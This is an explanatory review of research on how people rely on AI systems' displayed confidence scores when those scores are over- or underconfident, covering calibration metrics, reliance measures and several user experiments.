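# How people rely on an AI's displayed confidence when that confidence is miscalibrated

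## What calibration and reliance mean, and how they are measured

Many AI systems display their confidence alongside their answers. An image classifier may show "melanoma, 87%" under a photograph of a mole, and a chatbot may begin its reply with "I'm fairly sure". A classifier's number is usually the highest probability the model computed among all the possible answers. People can use such a score to decide when to accept the AI's answer and when to keep their own. An overall accuracy figure does not help them decide, because it is the same for every question.

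The score helps only if it matches how often the AI is right, and often it does not. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small image-recognition network designed in the 1990s with a 110-layer network from the 2010s. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer one got more pictures right, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have since displayed confidence scores that are too high or too low and recorded how people respond. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers measure.

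### The standard experiment

In a typical trial, the participant answers a question and often says how sure they are. The AI's answer then appears with its confidence, and the participant keeps or changes their first answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, in which the judge is the person who decides.

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave 94 online participants eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and working hours, and asked them to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants set their own confidence on a slider from 50% to 100% and then saw the AI's guess, which for one group came with a confidence score. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) used photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Their AI named the right city 70% of the time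 in every group, and they varied only the displayed confidence, which averaged 60%, 70% or 80%.

Without a person's first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who ends up with the AI's answer followed the AI or had already chosen it. Collecting the first answer also lets them see how people's confidence in their own judgment relates to whether they take the advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a recommendation that conflicted with their own answer.

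Another design omits the participant's first answer. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, then the AI's claim about which colour was most numerous and its confidence in that claim. Participants pressed "Correct" or "Wrong". The experimenters had made the dot counts equal, so the confidence score was the only usable clue. This isolates how people interpret the score, but it cannot show when they would set aside their own judgement for the AI's, because they have no answer of their own to give up.

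### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Of 100 answers shown at 80%, 80 should be right. With $\hat{Y}$ for the system's answer, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the stated confidence, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

A system is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the actual rate of correct answers, and underconfident when it is lower. The same system can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

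No finite set of answers lets anyone check the condition at every possible $p$. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which averages the gaps and weights each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

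Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the number of answers in all. Take an invented system that has answered 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 9 points. Because the system is overconfident at every confidence level, 9 points is also the difference between its average confidence (75%) and its overall accuracy (66%). The two figures can differ when the system is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others. If 28 of the 40 answers at 60% had been right, the system would have been underconfident at that level by 10 points. Average confidence would then exceed accuracy by only 3 points, while the ECE would rise to 11. The formula ignores the sign of each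 gap, so the ECE alone cannot show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident.

The experiments differ in how strictly they test calibration. Li and colleagues counted their AI as well calibrated when its average confidence equalled its overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether its more confident answers were right more often. Ma and colleagues checked two confidence levels separately. They picked ten cases with an average confidence of 60%, of which the AI got six right, and ten with an average of 90%, of which it got nine right.

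ECE is also unreliable in small samples. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model, measured it on samples of 200 answers in 15 bins of equal width, and consistently found large calibration errors. Chance produces these errors. In a bin of ten answers that each have an 80% chance of being right, exactly eight will be right only about 30% of the time. The rest of the time, the bin will show a gap of 10 points or more. Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these gaps add up instead of cancelling out. The result also depends on the number of bins and how the analyst draws them; bins holding equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. A participant who sees the AI answer only 20 or 30 questions also has too few answers to judge its calibration reliably.

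### Discrimination

Discrimination, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration does not measure this, and users need it at least as much as calibration. Two invented systems, each right on 60% of 200 questions, show the difference.

System A shows 95% confidence on half of its answers and is right on 85% of those. It shows 45% on the other half and is right on 35%, so its confidence is always 10 points too high. System B shows 60% on every answer and is right on 60% of them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to trust.

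A person who is right 60% of the time, whatever score the AI shows, does best with system A by accepting the answers marked 95% and keeping their own where it shows 45%. This makes them right 72.5% of the time. With system B, they are right 60% of the time whichever answers they accept. A's overconfidence doesn't change the person's best choices, even if they don't notice it, because the displayed 95% and the true 85% are both above 60%, and the displayed 45% and the true 35% are both below it.

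The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the score is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. System A has an AUC of about 0.76 and system B has one of 0.5. Discrimination can be perfect even when calibration is very poor. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the extreme case of a respondent who attaches 99% to every wrong answer and something higher to every right one. Developers can often repair calibration after training by remapping the scores, but improving discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training.

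*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested how much discrimination matters to people using an AI. Its 110 participants judged which colour of dot was most numerous, this time with a real majority colour, and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and confidence. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in AUC. Participants' initial answers were 53–57% correct. Their final answers were 67% correct with an AUC of 0.50, and 69%, 73% and 78% correct with AUCs of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99. That 11-point range is large for AIs of identical accuracy. Participants using a fifth AI, which was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99, also reached 78%. The groups were small, with 21 to 23 people each, and participants learned the correct answer after each of their 100 trials, which most users of real systems do not.

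### Counting reliance

Reliance is what a person does with advice, not how much trust they report on a questionnaire. Researchers measure it as rates, and studies are hard to compare mainly because those rates have different denominators.

| Measure | Counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | Tasks on which the person switches to the AI's answer | Tasks on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's |
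| Over-reliance rate | Tasks on which the person ends with the AI's wrong answer | Tasks on which the AI is wrong |
| Under-reliance rate | Tasks on which the person ends without the AI's right answer | Tasks on which the AI is right |
| Hit rate | Trials on which the person calls a right AI answer "Correct" | Trials on which the AI is right |
| False-alarm rate | Trials on which the person calls a wrong AI answer "Correct" | Trials on which the AI is wrong |

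The hit and false-alarm rates are used when people only judge the AI's answers. Neither rate means much alone, since someone who presses "Correct" every time scores 100% on both. The over-reliance and under-reliance rates follow Ma and colleagues, whose task had two options. Some researchers use a stricter version that counts only tasks where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's, because a person who already had the AI's wrong answer did not get it from the AI.

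The choice can change a result beyond recognition. Li and colleagues call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", and they report disuse of 73% even for the well-calibrated AI. That sounds like mass rejection of good advice. But they count a task as disuse whenever the participant "did not switch" to the AI's correct answer, and the reported averages fit a denominator of all 21 tasks on which the AI was right, including those where the participant had the right city from the start and had nothing to switch. Participants without help were right about 65% of the time. If that held for these tasks, then out of every 100 pieces of right advice about 65 told people what they already thought, 27 changed their minds, and 8 met with refusal. On the stricter count the refusal rate is 8 out of 35, or roughly 23%. This is a back-of-envelope reconstruction, but the lesson about reading such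 percentages does not depend on the exact figures. (The misuse figures do not fit the matching denominator of all nine tasks on which the AI was wrong, so the two rates are probably not mirror images of each other.)

### What a rational user would do

None of these rates says how much reliance would be right. For that, researchers compare people with an idealised user who knows the true odds. Li and Steyvers state the rule in their 2025 framework: take the AI's answer when

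$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{its displayed score}) \;\geq\; P(\text{own answer right}),$$

and otherwise keep your own. The left-hand side is the AI's actual success rate at that score, which may differ from the score itself.

In their model, a user who knows how often the AI is right at each displayed score corrects for any miscalibration. The accuracy this user reaches therefore depends on the user's own confidence, the AI's accuracy and the AI's discrimination, but not on how far the displayed scores are above or below the true rates. Any harm from miscalibration comes through people who do not know the true rates or do not act on them.

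In the middle row of the invented table, the AI shows 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time. A user who is 75% sure of a different answer will accept the AI's answer if they take the score at face value, as an 80% chance of being right. If they have mentally recalibrated the score to 70%, they will correctly reject the answer. The two readings lead to different decisions only when the user's own confidence lies between the true rate and the displayed one. A user who is 60% sure would accept the AI's answer either way, and one who is 90% sure would reject it either way. A miscalibrated score can therefore be harmless to someone who knows very little or a great deal, but mislead someone who is about as accurate as the AI.

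The comparison is simplified because it ignores the disagreement itself. Two different answers cannot both be right, so the chances of 75% and 70% cannot both hold once the answers are known to differ. On a question with two options and independent errors, the user's chance falls to about 56% and the AI's to about 44%. The user's chance is still higher, so the decision stays the same, provided the 75% and the 70% already take account of each other. They may not if hard questions lower both parties' confidence together. The rule also makes the generous assumption that the user's 75% is accurate. Ma and colleagues computed an ECE for their participants' self-confidence and found that people with a higher ECE also had higher rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.40.

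Outcome-based rates can count a good decision as a mistake. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being right, the user has a 60% chance, and the AI turns out to be wrong. Following the AI was still the right decision, but the over-reliance rate counts it as a mistake. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines over-reliance as adopting the AI's answer more often than the benchmark's rational user would, counting only cases where the person and the AI disagree. It divides the shortfall from the rational user's score into two parts. "Reliance loss" comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. "Discrimination loss" comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Discrimination here means the person's ability to tell good advice from bad, not a property of the AI's score. Someone who should take the AI's answer in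 60 disagreements out of 100, and does take it in 60, but often in the wrong ones, has discrimination loss but no reliance loss.

Few of the experiments on miscalibrated confidence report their results this way. The cruder rates can still be used for the narrower purpose of testing whether the displayed confidence affects reliance. When two groups get the same answers from an AI and only the displayed scores differ, a user who knew the true accuracy rates would make the same decisions in either group, so a difference in over-reliance between the groups suggests that the display caused it.

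## How people use a displayed confidence score

A wrong confidence score can mislead only people who use the score. Experiments that raise or lower the score therefore depend on people following an AI more often when it shows high confidence than low. There is good evidence that they do when each person sees a mix of high and low scores, but the effect on behaviour is weak when each person sees only high or only low scores.

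### Whether people follow the number

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with scores that closely matched the model's accuracy. They gave 72 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the income-guessing task that Ma and colleagues later used. To bring participants close to the model's level, they showed beside each fact about a person how many people out of ten with that attribute earned more than $50,000. Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, learning after each one whether they and the model had been right. Half of them saw the model's confidence, worded as the number of times out of 10 that it was right on similar people. Eight of the 40 cases came from each ten-point band of model confidence between 50% and 100%, so everyone had many cases where the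 model was uncertain.

Participants who saw no score switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of its confidence. Those who saw the score switched much more often when it was above 80%. Below 80% the two groups differed little, although below 60% the people with the score seemed to follow the model slightly less. The score therefore mainly encouraged people to accept confident answers, and did much less to discourage them from accepting doubtful ones. The pattern also held for participants who had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer. Nine more people saw a bar chart of how each fact had affected the prediction, with no score, and they switched about equally often at every confidence level.

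*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used a much larger sample and found a much weaker effect on behaviour. Its 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. For each case, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and then estimated the chance that the model was right. Some workers saw only confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and the rest saw only scores between 0.8 and 1. An on-screen reminder gave the model's accuracy on past data as either 60% or 90%. After 20 cases, the workers learned how many the model had got right (either 11 or 19), and then judged 20 more.

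Over the first 20 cases with the model that got 11 right, workers who saw high scores rated its answers as 7.2 points more likely to be right than did workers who saw low scores on the same answers. If the scores were spread evenly across their ranges, the two groups saw scores about 25 points apart, so the difference in their ratings was less than a third of what it would have been if they had taken the scores at face value.

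The workers hardly acted on the difference. The table gives effects over the last 20 cases as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Rechkemmer and Yin also give a 95% interval for each effect.

| What differed between the groups | Effect on belief that the model is right | Effect on switching to its answer |
|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence scores | 0.56 (0.44 to 0.67) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) |
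| Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 (0.16 to 0.38) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 (0.33 to 0.57) | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.88) |

Confidence had the largest effect on what people believed and the smallest on what they did. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also point out that the belief question used the same 0-to-1 scale as the score, so workers may have started from the displayed score when answering. Finally, they suggest that people may switch to the model's prediction only once their belief in the model passes some threshold, in which case a shift of 7 points would change few decisions.

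Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Zhang and colleagues' participants saw scores from 50% to 100% in one sitting, so they could use them to decide which answers to doubt. Someone who sees only 0.85, 0.93 and 0.97 can't easily do that. Rechkemmer and Yin's workers also saw the accuracy figure with every case, which gave them another way to judge the model as a whole. On this reading, people use scores to choose among an AI's answers, but the general level of the scores matters less when they also know the AI's track record. This is an inference from two experiments that also differed in task and feedback. If it is right, it matters for overconfidence, because an overconfident system often gives high scores to nearly all its answers.

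### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists studied the same question with human advisers before anyone tested it with AI. They call the assumption that a more confident source is more accurate the confidence heuristic. The term comes from *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), in which Price and Stone showed college students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the second and third his confidence affected how knowledgeable they thought he was.

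Students could also have come to prefer the overconfident adviser by checking which adviser was closer on each stock, without using any rule of thumb about confidence. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, note that both advisers always leaned the same way on a stock, but the overconfident one added 15 points. When the calibrated adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, for example, the overconfident one gave it 80%. The advisers leaned the right way on 18 of the 24 stocks, so the overconfident adviser's number was closer to what happened on those 18 and further away on the other six.

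Confidence can also count against a source. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. In one experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confident and one unsure. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible.

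Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded that people presume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about a source's calibration. This account and the confidence heuristic make different predictions only once people know how the source has performed. Before then, both predict that people will favor the more confident source.

Sah and colleagues tested this by varying confidence and accuracy separately. In their first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. They spread their confidence over 14 ten-pound intervals, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. The fictional advisers had supposedly seen full-body pictures. They claimed either about 95% or about 30% confidence, and on the first five photographs they were either always right or always wrong. Even a claim of 30% implied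 better accuracy than chance, since a random guess among 14 intervals would be right 7% of the time.

The researchers measured the advisers' influence in two ways. Participants rated the adviser's competence, reliability and similar qualities, and the average of those ratings gave a credibility score. Sah and colleagues also calculated how far the advice moved each estimate:

$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

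A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they moved all the way to it.

Sah and colleagues found that people rated advisers as more credible when their confidence matched their accuracy. Among advisers who were always right, the confident one scored 4.00 for credibility and the unsure one 3.67. Among those who were always wrong, the confident one scored 2.23 and the unsure one 2.84. However, the adviser's confidence made no reliable difference to how much people used the advice, whether the adviser was accurate or not. People moved their estimates 84% of the way toward the advice of accurate advisers and 54% of the way toward that of inaccurate ones.

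This split suggests that trust questionnaires can mislead as a guide to reliance, because reported trust can drop without a drop in reliance. It doesn't prove that overconfidence has no effect on advice-taking. The study had only about 46 people per adviser, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of movement may be less reliable than the averaged ratings.

Their second experiment, with 377 people, varied what participants could learn about the adviser. One group got free feedback after every photograph, another got none, and a third could buy it for one lottery ticket. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

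| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Movement toward the 95% adviser | Movement toward the 30% adviser | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% | No |
| None | 93% | 60% | Yes |
| For sale | 77% | 54% | Yes |

People who had no feedback or had to pay for it gave more weight to the confident adviser, whether or not he was right. Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When feedback was for sale, 53% of those with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. A high confidence score may likewise make AI users less likely to look up the right answer, which is often the only way they learn it.

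Not everyone uses this heuristic. *When Less Confident Forecasts Signal More Expertise* reports that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who make several forecasts can seem more expert with lower average confidence if their confidence varies more between forecasts. This fits the idea that people find differences between scores more informative than high scores.

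(Both lines of work concern what people infer from a source's confidence. Their expectations of an AI's scores before they have seen any results are a separate matter, and so is confidence expressed in words.)

### The user's own confidence

People also weigh a displayed score against how sure they already are. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) asked 135 people to name the objects in distorted photographs and rate their confidence as low, medium or high before seeing any advice. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less often they switched.

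Comparing one's own confidence with the AI's displayed score is sensible only if one's own confidence is accurate. Suppose the AI displays 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. A user who is right 65% of the time but feels 85% sure will keep an answer they should give up. A user who is right 85% of the time but feels 65% sure will give up an answer they should keep. In both cases the AI's score is calibrated, and the error comes from the user's misjudgment of their own accuracy.

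After linking poorly calibrated self-confidence to both kinds of mistake, Ma and colleagues tried to improve people's calibration. They first tested three methods without an AI: an exercise called "Think the Opposite", another that framed answers as bets, and feedback on how well participants' confidence had matched their results. "Think the Opposite" and feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but participants found "Think the Opposite" more complex and demanding, and they liked it less.

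Ma and colleagues then reintroduced the AI's advice. People with calibrated self-confidence rejected less of the AI's correct advice and did better on the task, but they accepted just as much of its wrong advice. This may be because calibration mostly lowered people's confidence. People who become less sure of their own answers will accept more advice, whether right or wrong, which reduces under-reliance but not over-reliance. Calibration helps users compare their own confidence with the AI's, but it gives them no new way to tell when the AI is confidently wrong.

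Seeing advice can also change how confident people are in their own answer. Woo (2025), in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, found that people tended to become less sure of their answer when a highly confident adviser disagreed with it, and more sure when the adviser agreed. A hesitant adviser could lower people's confidence even by agreeing with them. This happened when the adviser was unsure despite clear evidence, and most consistently when people were far more confident than an adviser they took to be an expert. People seem to have treated the adviser's doubt as evidence about their own judgement.

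These advisers were human. The evidence with AI is thinner, but *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that people who had an AI's help were slightly more confident than people who worked alone. An AI's score may therefore affect users' confidence in their own answers as well as in the AI's. A user who is 75% sure of an answer and sees the AI give a different one at 90% may trust the AI more and their own answer less. Experiments that record self-confidence only before the advice appears will miss any change in it afterward.

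### Why better-directed reliance may not improve decisions

Zhang and colleagues found no reliable difference in the accuracy of final answers between people who saw the model's confidence score and people who didn't. The researchers had expected that people who followed confident answers more often would also be right more often. Participants' own answers were 65% correct, and the model's were 75% correct.

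A little arithmetic shows how hard it was to gain anything. On a question with two options, whenever the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let $h$ be the person's accuracy, $a$ the AI's accuracy and $s$ the share of disagreements in which the person switches. If switching is unrelated to which of them is right, then

$$\text{final accuracy} = h + s\,(a - h).$$

If the AI is 10 percentage points more accurate than the person, raising the switching rate by 20 points would raise accuracy by only 2 points. Each half of the experiment produced 1,440 final answers, and the standard error of a difference between two samples of that size is about 1.7 points, before allowing for differences between people. The experiment could easily have missed a real 2-point gain.

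A score can do better than the formula if it leads people to switch to the model's answer in the right cases, but this requires other cases where they should keep their own. Here, participants were on average less accurate than the model in every confidence band, including the lowest, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. With only two options, the average participant would have done best by taking the model's answer in every disagreement, whatever the score. The score did increase switching at high confidence, but people rarely disagreed with the model there.

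Zhang and colleagues tried to give people an advantage over the model by hiding marital status from it in half of the conditions and telling participants so. This made no reliable difference to how often people switched. The model was still 83% accurate on a test set without marital status, compared with 84% with it, so the extra information gave participants very little advantage.

In the coloured-dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, by contrast, scores with better discrimination improved decisions. When discrimination was near-perfect, a low score meant the AI's answer was almost certainly wrong, so even a person who was right only slightly more than half the time did better to ignore that answer. A score can improve decisions only if the AI is less accurate at low confidence than the person is alone.

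Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found that the same display could help or harm. Each participant worked with one of three image classifiers, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. Half of the participants saw the possible answers coloured in shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence. The others saw only the classifier's top answer in a fixed green.

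| Classifier | Change in the odds of switching when confidence was visible | Change in the odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | +56% | −23% |
| About as accurate as people | +41% | No reliable change |
| More accurate than people | −30% | +14% |

For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, the two reliable changes in accuracy are a fall to about 64% with the worst classifier and a rise to about 73% with the best. People switched less with the best classifier and were right more often, which suggests that they chose better when to switch. With the middle one they switched more but were no more accurate. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier did harm because its confidence was the most poorly calibrated, but it was also the least accurate, and their experiment doesn't show which caused the harm. The shading also showed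 people the classifier's second and third choices, so some of the effect may come from the extra options rather than the confidence.

These experiments can't show whether people use a number, a label or a colour best, because each used a different task as well as a different format. Zhang and colleagues gave frequencies, Rechkemmer and Yin gave decimals, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues gave colours. Rechkemmer and Yin say that words or graphics might have changed their results.

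Even a display that people understand or appreciate may not help them decide. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, explained a system's overall accuracy by comparing it to familiar things. They found that people understood the accuracy better, but this did not necessarily improve their reliance on the system or the team's performance. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, had people monitor image classifiers that performed poorly. When a classifier gave low confidence to its errors on kinds of images it had not been trained on, people viewed how it worked more favorably but did worse on the task.

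## How miscalibrated scores change the acceptance of right and wrong advice

In the first of two experiments with city photographs, Li and colleagues kept the AI's answers the same and changed only the confidence scores beside them. They counted people's responses to right and wrong advice separately.

### When only the level of confidence differs

Li and colleagues recruited 126 paid participants through the website Prolific and randomly assigned them to an underconfident, a calibrated or an overconfident AI. Each person named the city in ten practice photographs and then in 30 more, answering once before seeing the AI's answer and once after. The AI got 21 of the 30 right in every group, and its individual confidence scores were within 15 points of the group's average. The researchers never told participants the correct answers, because users of real systems seldom get immediate feedback.

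The table gives Li and colleagues' own misuse and disuse rates, along with the gain in accuracy from first answers to final ones.

| | Underconfident AI (60%) | Calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance ("misuse") | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Under-reliance ("disuse") | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Gain in accuracy | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

Overconfidence raised over-reliance by 13 percentage points, and underconfidence raised under-reliance by 10. Both differences were statistically significant, but their sizes are uncertain because each group had only about 42 people. In the underconfident group, individual over-reliance rates had a standard deviation of 21 points. If the other groups varied as much, the true effect of overconfidence on over-reliance could be anywhere from about 4 to 22 points.

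The unchanged results are harder to interpret. Under-reliance was the same with the overconfident AI as with the calibrated one, although one would expect a higher score to make people accept more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Part of the reason is probably that the disuse rate also counts photographs on which the participant already had the right city. By the earlier reconstruction, only about 8 of the calibrated group's 73 points were refusals of right advice. Even if overconfidence had halved those refusals, the rate would have fallen by only about 4 points, which could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

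The same reconstruction makes underconfidence look worse than the table does. At a disuse rate of 83%, people using the underconfident AI would have rejected about 18 of every 35 pieces of right advice that contradicted them, or about half of the right advice that could have helped them. People using the calibrated AI would have rejected 8 of every 35. This assumes that all three groups started out equally accurate on those photographs.

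Miscalibration modestly reduced the number of correct answers per person. Over 30 photographs, participants gained a net of about 3.6 correct answers with the calibrated AI, 2.2 with the overconfident AI and 2.0 with the underconfident AI. Since people got 65% right without help, these gains would have brought them to roughly 77%, 72% and 72%, all above the AI's own 70%. Miscalibration removed about two-fifths of the benefit of having an AI, but all three groups still did better with the AI than without it.

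Li and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to test whether miscalibration affects accuracy by way of misuse and disuse, and found that these "fully" mediated the effect. This adds little, because accuracy changes only when people change their answers, and the rates of misuse and disuse are mostly counts of those changes.

In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, higher scores hardly changed behaviour, probably because participants also knew the model's track record. Li and colleagues gave their participants no accuracy figure and no feedback, so the score was the only direct information about how good the AI was, as it usually is for users of a new system.

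### Why so few people noticed

After the ten practice photographs, Li and colleagues asked participants whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Of the participants with an overconfident AI, 26% answered correctly, as did 29% of those with an underconfident AI. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so there is no sign that participants detected the miscalibration.

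Participants had very little evidence for detecting the miscalibration because, without feedback, they could judge the AI only by how often it agreed with them. For example, a participant who is right 65% of the time and an AI that is right 70% of the time will agree on about 51% of photographs, if their errors are independent and split equally between the two wrong cities. If the AI were right 80% of the time, as the overconfident one appeared to be, they would agree on about 56%. Over ten photographs, that is a difference of about half a photograph, and a participant would also have to know their own accuracy to make use of it.

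Nobody could have detected the miscalibration much better under those conditions, so the low detection rate does not show that participants were careless or gullible. It does show that users will not discover a 10-point error just by working with the system. Li and colleagues conclude that people in this position assume the AI's confidence is accurate. In a second experiment, participants were told about the miscalibration and received feedback. Most of them recognised it, but their decisions were no more accurate. Li and Steyvers found in a study of 200 participants that feedback alone can also teach people to correct the scores.

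### When confidence points the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled in Italian as highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer and their rating. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot, people were right on about 26% of the puzzles, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

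Fregosi and colleagues called a puzzle calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated, and the other five were labeled medium confidence. From first to final answers, accuracy rose by 20 points on the calibrated puzzles (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (95% interval 0 to 4).

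They summarised the two kinds of mistake with two ratios. When the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, *automation bias* is the number of times people gave up the right answer divided by the number of times they kept it. When the person was wrong and the AI was right, *conservatism bias* is the number of times people stayed wrong divided by the number of times they corrected themselves. A ratio above 1 means that the mistake was more common than the good decision.

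The published formulas express each measure as a ratio of odds. If we read each value more simply, as the number of mistakes per good decision, we can convert it into an approximate percentage.

| Label on the advice | Automation bias | Right first answers given up | Conservatism bias | Wrong first answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 32% | 0.53 | 35% |
| Medium | 0.07 | 7% | 1.44 | 59% |
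| Low | 0.14 | 12% | 5.96 | 86% |

The percentages are roughly consistent with the reported accuracy gains of 20 points on the calibrated items and 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. If first answers were 26% correct, as in the pilot, and the AI was right on half of each set of items, the percentages imply gains of about 23 points and 1 point. Under the same assumptions, people gained about 5 points on the miscalibrated items from right advice with a low confidence label, but lost about 4 points from wrong advice with a high one.

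Accepting wrong advice shown with high confidence has had more attention, but in this experiment, ignoring right advice shown with low confidence left far more answers wrong. When right advice carried a low-confidence label, about 63% of all answers were wrong and stayed wrong. When wrong advice carried a high-confidence label, about 8% of all answers went from right to wrong. Participants' first answers were so often wrong that there were few right ones for wrong advice to change. A group with the same tendencies whose first answers were usually right would have been harmed more by accepting wrong advice.

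### What that experiment measured

Calibration, as the word has been used so far, is a property of many answers, so a single answer cannot be miscalibrated. Suppose an AI gives 20 answers at 75% confidence and gets 15 right, then gives 20 more at 25% and gets 5 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but the item-by-item definition would class ten of its 40 answers as miscalibrated, because five of the answers at 75% were wrong and five of those at 25% were right. Any calibrated system that is sometimes unsure will produce some answers like these.

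In the published results, automation bias was 0.46 for miscalibrated items and 0.14 for calibrated ones. It was also 0.46 for high-confidence items and 0.14 for low-confidence ones, with identical intervals. The results match because the measure uses only wrong advice, and a wrong answer counts as miscalibrated exactly when its confidence is high, so both splits make the same comparison. The same applies to conservatism bias, where the values on the two splits are nearly the same (6.29 and 5.96 for the mistaken refusals, 0.54 and 0.53 for the others).

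All 184 people in the experiment used the same AI, whose high and low confidence labels were helpful on eight puzzles and misleading on seven, so the experiment did not compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one. The analysis separated the puzzles where following the label helped from those where it hurt. Anyone who pays attention to the labels will do better on the first group, however well or badly the system is calibrated, so the 18-point gap is not an estimate of what a developer would gain by calibrating a system. The experiment is good evidence that people follow verbal labels of this kind, even when the labels are misleading.

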